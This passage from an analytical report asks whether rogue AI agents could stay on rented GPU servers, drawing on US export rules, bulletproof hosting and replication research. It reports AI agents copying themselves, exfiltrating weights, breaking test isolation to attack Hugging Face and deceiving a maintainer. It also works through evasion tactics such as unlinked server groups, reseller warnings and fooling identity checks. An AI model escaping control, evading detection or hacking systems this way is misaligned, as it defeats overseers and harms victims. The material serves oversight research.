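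One eight-GPU server would use about 1% of the threshold. The rule is designed to stop companies from training advanced models on rented chips, not to catch small tenants. It also depends on where a customer is based, so it would not cover a criminal or a rogue AI agent renting through a French company, no matter how much capacity they rented.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work between them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule is unclear about whether an operator has to add up what separate restricted customers use. If three Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in one data centre, each uses 4.8 million TPP, well under the threshold, but together they use 14.4 million.

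The rule also covers customers' customers. A licence may be needed if the data centre serves, for example, a Singaporean company that trains AI models for a Chinese one or merely supplies it with models. Even if the chips were exported lawfully, the company that holds them needs a licence if their use later changes, whether or not it took part in the original export.

Suppliers must therefore find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers. If the data centre can't or won't explain, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. Jones Day adds that "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability of such use. The EU sanctions rules that applied to Stark's suppliers are nearly the reverse, because they generally excuse a company that did not know whom it was serving. Under the American rule, a provider that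 sells to resellers without asking about their customers would get little protection from not knowing who those customers were.

The rule is harder to apply to brokers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the duties fall on companies that supply the hardware and companies that possess it after export, such as data-centre operators. A broker that only introduces a buyer to a seller does neither. The rule would probably affect such a broker through contracts, if operators refuse capacity deals that don't name the final user. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects many existing contracts to need changes because they don't give operators that information.

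Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 or face export restrictions. This part of the rule does not define "significant volume". The 90-day delay applies only to these existing arrangements, although Tom's Hardware gives the impression that it applies to the whole rule.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the supplier files reports. China's foreign ministry called the measures "economic coercion".

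### Doubts about the rule's legal basis

Congress was already considering a law for the same purpose. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to give BIS explicit authority over remote access to restricted items. It was still before Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), and the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The bill lapses if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

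The sponsors' argument for the bill has become awkward for BIS. When senators introduced their version, a press release from Senator McCormick's office (2025) stated that under current law BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreign users trained AI models on American chips remotely. BIS had supported the bill, and WilmerHale reads that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed new powers. WilmerHale also describes the November rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's powers.

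BIS now says that its October 2023 rule already covered rented chips. National Law Review notes that this would make years of apparently lawful rentals illegal after the fact. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims "contestable". A company that rented chips to Chinese customers in 2024 could cite the advice of 2009 and 2014. If a court agreed that BIS lacks the authority, it could strike down the rule's restrictions on renting and leave the older limits on shipping chips in place.

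Even the Senate bill might leave gaps. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that it defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly and recommends a wider definition.

### Proposals to verify large customers

The export rules cover only some countries, but researchers have proposed checks on large computing customers from any country. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggested that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to verify customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. The scheme would apply above a threshold that changes over time, so that it covers developers of the most advanced models and exempts most others. They also wanted the government to design the scheme with industry and persuade other countries to adopt similar ones.

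The November rule includes some of these features, such as a threshold and checks on customers, but it applies based on a customer's nationality rather than the risk posed by its work. It is also an American rule that can penalize foreign companies, whereas Egan and Heim had hoped for agreement between countries. The broader American proposal to identify cloud customers has not become law.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes stricter controls as part of a system that could pause the development of dangerous AI. Cloud providers would have to log all use of their machines under each user's identity, report suspicious activity, and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone they had not verified. The chips could also report heavy use to a regulator, so the regulator would not depend entirely on the provider's records.

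These proposals do not account for subletting. A provider can link its logs to a verified name, but if a sub-tenant uses the tenant's account, that name is the tenant's. Reports from the chips could likewise show that 1,000 GPUs were busy for a month, but not who was using them. Customer checks would have to continue down the chain of sub-tenants, as the November rule attempts for Chinese companies. Small users would still fall below any threshold designed for training advanced models.

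### The comparison with bulletproof hosting

GPUs cost far more than the servers that bulletproof hosts resell. At $5 an hour, one B300 costs about $3,650 a month, roughly a hundred times the $35 median monthly price of a MaxiDed virtual server that allowed abuse. The B300 is new, and older GPUs are much cheaper, but a GPU at a tenth of its price would still cost about ten times as much as the virtual server.

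A cloud company loses little when someone rents an ordinary server with a stolen card, but a neocloud could lose thousands of dollars on a single GPU, so it has a strong reason to check that new customers can pay. Those checks protect it from fraud but don't stop a tenant who pays on time from subletting to somebody else.

GPU scarcity also discourages this kind of abuse. A neocloud with customers waiting for capacity doesn't need suspicious ones, unlike a cheap hosting company with empty servers. Anyone who lost a GPU rental would have to find another in a tight market and move large model files to it, whereas a bulletproof host can move a phishing page in minutes. Startups trying to get rid of unwanted servers have more reason to accept suspicious customers, because an empty GPU costs them money every hour.

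Governments can count GPUs more easily than virtual servers. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A US Senate proposal would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to keep them out of unauthorised places. Both measures would help against smuggling but would do little to find a hidden tenant, because the chips that tenant rents are where the owner declared them.

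The largest difference is that a hidden GPU tenant may never give anyone a reason to complain. Researchers find bulletproof hosts through phishing pages, spam, control servers and the domain names that lead to them. Training an AI model, or running one privately, need not produce any of these. Without them, banks have nothing to report, the addresses stay off blocklists, and passive DNS may have nothing to record. Even at MaxiDed, most rentals lasted as long as the customer had paid for, and a GPU tenant who harmed nobody outside the data centre would probably be less likely to be cut off early.

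Unlike bulletproof resellers, the startups and brokers in the GPU market may know little about their customers, and there is no public evidence that any of them sells concealment. Until November 2026, Chinese companies also had little need for it because they could apparently rent the chips in their own names. The new rule gives them a reason to hide, so the lack of documented cases before the rule is weak evidence about what will happen under it.

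## Whether a rogue AI agent could stay on rented servers this way

MaxiDed, Funnull and Stark all had people who could open accounts, pay rent and start again after a shutdown. A rogue AI agent would have to do these things itself. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps, such as running commands or filling in forms, and it is rogue if it runs outside the control of its developer or any authorised operator. To stay online as a bulletproof host's customers do, the agent would have to find and pay for a replacement whenever a provider switched off one of its servers, and keep doing so for months without anyone linking its servers to each other.

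### Where the model runs

Many agents are small programs that send each step to a model on a company's computers and act on the reply, so a cheap virtual server can run one. But the company that runs the model receives every request and can close the account, which leaves the program on the rented server unable to act. An agent might have spare accounts, since the relay operators that Team Cymru counted show that people can get access to AI models in other people's names. Those accounts would still be with a few model companies, and each company can compare how its accounts behave.

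Other agents could run their own copy of a model, which requires the model's weights (the large file of numbers that training produces) and usually a machine with GPUs. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download them. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. The smaller ones run on a single A100, an older Nvidia GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, while the largest needs two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. A single A100 costs roughly $730 to $1,460 a month, or 20 to 40 times the median price of MaxiDed's virtual servers that allowed abuse.

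No company can remotely switch off an open-weight model, so stopping an agent that runs on one means finding its machine. An agent based on a company's unpublished model would first have to steal the weights. Air and colleagues note that the most capable models may need specialised equipment to run.

### The argument about hidden copies

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an analysis of "rogue replication" in November 2024. Air and colleagues credit the analysis with treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. METR argued that authorities would struggle to shut down many hidden copies of an agent. The MaxiDed case partly supports this, because police seized the platform but not most of the rented servers.

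Later warnings have mostly been about hacked machines. Air and colleagues write that there is "no single off switch" for agents that have left their original infrastructure and started to copy themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. An agent using a botnet would not have to pay rent or pass identity checks, so these warnings are little help in judging how an agent would fare as a tenant. They suggest that an agent good at breaking into computers would have less need to rent any.

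Some experts think the danger is overstated. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in a study that Anthropic published in October 2026, according to Geo.tv's *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility was reasonable to consider but said nobody yet knows how likely it is. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy no longer lists self-replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases.

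Growth would also make an agent easier to find. More servers mean more accounts and payments, and an agent that pays its rent through crime would leave more victims to complain. A small group of copies would be harder to notice but could do less.

Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in an environment already set up to run powerful models, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*. An agent inside an AI company would find GPUs and the software to run models already in place, so it would have no reason to open an account with a hosting company unless someone forced it off those machines.

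### Tests of the separate skills

In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *RepliBench*, a benchmark for these skills. It has 20 groups of tasks in four areas: getting hold of a model's weights, obtaining money and computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping access to those machines and avoiding human control (persistence). Many tasks use simulated versions of real services. In one, the agent signs up for an AWS account and gets through email and text message checks. In another, it has to fool a simple identity check with a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card.

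AISI tested seven leading models. The best had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, or on nine of them in their hardest versions. That is a generous standard, as the formula shows:

chance of at least one success in ten = 1 − (1 − p)^10

Here p is the chance of success in a single attempt, and a p of about 6.7% is enough for the result to reach 50%. Failed attempts have no consequences in a test, but a real provider that received nine failed sign-ups from related accounts could notice any of them.

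The models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, choosing a server of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. They failed the identity check completely, but AISI expected it to become easier for later models because image generators had improved since the test. AISI concluded that the models would face significant barriers in the ordinary financial system without human help. The models also struggled to set up copies that kept running.

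AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 groups. On these, the success rate rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models in summer 2025. The combined score does not show whether any model had learned to pass the identity check. Models were still best at obtaining money and computing power and weakest at installing copies and keeping access to them.

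AISI considered these models "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where an agent has to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The test tasks are also simpler than the real ones.

AISI had seen no model try to copy itself without being prompted. Other researchers have provoked such attempts. Air and colleagues cite a study in which over half of the tested models tried to replicate when they controlled a cluster of machines and came under operational pressure. In another study, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, it tried in 0.5% of trials.

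### Tests of the whole process

Renting a server gives the tenant access without any hacking, so the most relevant experiment is one in which Pan and colleagues (2025) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model direct access to a second machine. The model produced a working copy of itself there in 70% of attempts, according to Air and colleagues.

Air and colleagues, who work with Palisade Research, made the task harder by having the agent break into the second machine first. Each target ran a web application with one simple security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, extract a login, transfer the weights and start the model. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

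| Model that did the work | Release | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which makes sense when the concern is an agent that has already gone rogue. But there were many refusals. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 times. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their weights are on their developers' servers, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

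The researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B once on a machine in Canada and left it alone. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next target. The researchers had rented all four virtual machines from three cloud companies, so the agent never opened an account, paid a bill or dealt with a complaint. They ended the experiment after the third copy, so it shows that copies can spread but not how long they would last.

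The agent had the locations of its targets, which had none of the usual defences. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle on the real internet to be finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs.

An October 2026 Anthropic study looked at ways around the shortage of GPUs. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die* reports that researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them. It produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or about 34,000 a day. In another test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread a smaller model to all eight virtual devices on a test network in four of five trials, and to seven in the fifth. The researchers had made the devices easy to access, and GLM-5.2 was too large to install copies of itself on them.

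According to Geo.tv, Anthropic found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate tasks but rarely completed the whole process reliably. It estimated that they might complete it reliably by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the historical rate. Anthropic sells AI models and has been calling for slower development, so outside researchers need to repeat the work before anyone relies on the forecast.

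None of these experiments tested an agent that had to keep paying for its servers. Press reports from December 2026 still named lasting access to servers as an obstacle. Albeu's account of the TechCrunch article lists payment and, in some cases, identity checks among the reasons. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* adds that an agent could use hacked machines, so the need to pay is not an absolute barrier.

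### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got past controls that should have isolated them from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of its production servers and gained full control of at least one. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days and about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

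The breach is good evidence that agents can break into servers and coordinate in large numbers. It also shows that a company's ability to switch off its own model helps only once somebody notices a problem. The agents had compromised Hugging Face's production systems by 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials, it learned they had already been revoked (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

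The breach provides much less evidence about renting. An unreleased OpenAI model did most of the work, so the agents depended on a model that OpenAI could turn off. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI also reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. Funnull, by comparison, had gone through some 1,400 cloud addresses by January 2025.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November that agents had taken over "a big chunk" of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. If so, the case fits Gray's view that unauthorised copies are more likely to run on a developer's own machines than on a hosting company's.

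OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the evaluation. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to calling such events "rogue" because the word makes software sound human and obscures other issues. The objection matters here because an agent that breaks rules to finish a test has no need for a server after the test ends.

AISI had an incident of its own on 28 July, while running a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI later identified 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, across 10 of the runs (8%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious sequence, an agent used sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against the maintainer of a software project. The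 maintainer rejected the agent's code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone had been harmed.

AISI's *Incident Report* says the tests were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. AISI had also not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI acknowledged its choices partly enabled the behaviour. The 8% figure therefore does not show how often agents misbehave in normal use.

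AISI noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. It could do that because it controlled the machines the agents ran on. An ordinary hosting company would have the same control over a rented server, but it would probably not watch the tenant's traffic as closely.

Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), written after both incidents, distinguishes agents that break into other systems, agents that break out of their own, and agents that escape entirely. He says the first two have happened and treats full escape as hypothetical. Staying on rented servers would require a full escape.

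### Which parts of the resale trade carry over

The table compares the two kinds of agent.

| Part of the arrangement | Agent that calls a company's model | Agent with its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Light sign-up checks | Help, because cheap servers often have the lightest checks | Help less, because GPU companies have more to lose from unpaid bills |
| Disposable servers | Carry over, because there is little to reinstall | Carry over in part, because each replacement needs GPUs and a copy of the weights |
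| Reseller that handles complaints | Can delay the loss of a server but not of the model account | Can delay the loss of a server |
| Abuse spread over many providers | Works for the servers but not for the model account | Works poorly if it means splitting the model over weak machines |
| Redirectors | Hide the server from victims but not from the model company | Hide the GPU server from victims but not from its host |
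| Ordinary platforms as message channels | Carry over, but the platform can close the account | Carry over, but the platform can close the account |
| Shell companies and rebranding | Need human help or convincing identity documents | Need human help or convincing identity documents |

An agent could rent servers from a reseller without becoming one itself. MaxiDed, for example, accepted cryptocurrency, which the models in RepliBench could already handle. Bulletproof hosts turn some customers away, but a host might not know that a customer was an AI agent, and nobody has published a test of whether it would refuse one.

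A host like MaxiDed would leave the agent to get itself back online, the task models did worst on in AISI's tests. MaxiDed's database listed what each customer had rented, so the police who copied it could have found all of an agent's MaxiDed servers in one search. The company closed before the current demand for GPUs, and there is no public evidence that bulletproof hosts now rent out GPU servers.

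The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 GB, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 16 minutes. Air and colleagues found that the whole process of moving a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. A reseller that passes on complaints could give an agent enough warning to move, if the agent already had another GPU server to go to. If the provider switched the server off without warning, only a copy somewhere else would survive, and keeping a second copy running would double the rent.

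An agent would also need income. A copy running on one A100 would have to earn $730 to $1,460 a month to cover its rent, before it could pay for a second copy. In RepliBench, models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but real victims complain to banks and the police, so a GPU tenant who pays the rent through fraud is easier to find than one who harms nobody.

A human accomplice could supply the accounts, identity documents and money that an agent lacks, but would also give the police someone to question and arrest. An arrest might not take the servers offline, since many of yalishanda's customers stayed online after his arrest. But if the accomplice could no longer pay the rent, the agent would keep its servers only until the rent ran out, unless it found another source of money.

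### An example with 100 servers

Suppose an agent needs 100 servers running at all times for 90 days, and each lasts 30 days on average before a provider shuts it down or the rental ends. The number of replacements is:

replacements = servers × days / average lifetime = 100 × 90 / 30 = 300

Each replacement needs a payment and a new server, and usually a new account. Suppose there is a 1% chance each time that something about it, such as a reused email address or a distinctive set-up, lets an investigator find all the other servers. The agent escapes only if this never happens:

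chance of escaping = (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 4.9%

If each replacement has a 1% chance of exposing the agent, it has an even chance of being exposed within 69 replacements, which it would need in about three weeks. Nobody has measured the 1% figure, and the result depends heavily on it and on how long servers last.

| Servers | Average lifetime | Chance of exposure per replacement | Replacements in 90 days | Chance of escaping |
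|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 days | 1% | 300 | 5% |
| 100 | 30 days | 0.1% | 300 | 74% |
| 100 | 14 days | 1% | 643 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 90 days | 1% | 100 | 37% |
| 10 | 30 days | 1% | 30 | 74% |

The 14-day lifetime is a rough estimate for botnet control servers at DigitalOcean. A tenant that draws less attention might keep its servers much longer. Providers could therefore make escape less likely by ending abusive rentals sooner, even without getting better at linking accounts.

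If nobody can link the accounts, the 300 replacements would still lead to about three exposures, but the agent would lose only one server each time and could replace it. An agent could also divide its servers into ten groups of ten that have nothing in common. Each group would have a 74% chance of escaping exposure for 90 days, so on average about seven groups would be left. The chance of losing all ten groups would be about one in 700,000.

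However, an agent that kept every server on its own account would need 400 accounts in 90 days, counting the first 100. One false identity might be enough to open many linked accounts, but unlinked ones would need up to 400 identities and as many ways to pay. Identity checks therefore make it much harder to keep accounts unlinked than to open a single account. Rent would also be high if the agent ran its own model on every server. A hundred A100s would cost $216,000 to $432,000 over the 90 days, compared with about $7,500 for a hundred ordinary virtual servers at MaxiDed's median price of $25 a month.

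Investigators could also link servers rented under different names, because copies of one model may set them up in similar ways. They have linked other operators through reused SSH keys and shared certificate details. But Air and colleagues found that their copies used different transfer methods, folder names and start-up scripts from run to run, so this kind of clue may be less reliable for AI agents than for a person who reuses one script.

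The example also assumes that exposure ends the operation, but Funnull's network survived exposure by dropping its name and finding new accounts. An agent with its own copy of a model might rebuild in the same way if just one provider was slow to act and a copy survived there. If an agent instead calls a company's model, its servers are still linked through that model, even when they are rented under separate accounts. If all 100 servers use one model account, the company can stop them all by closing it, even if no investigator finds the servers.
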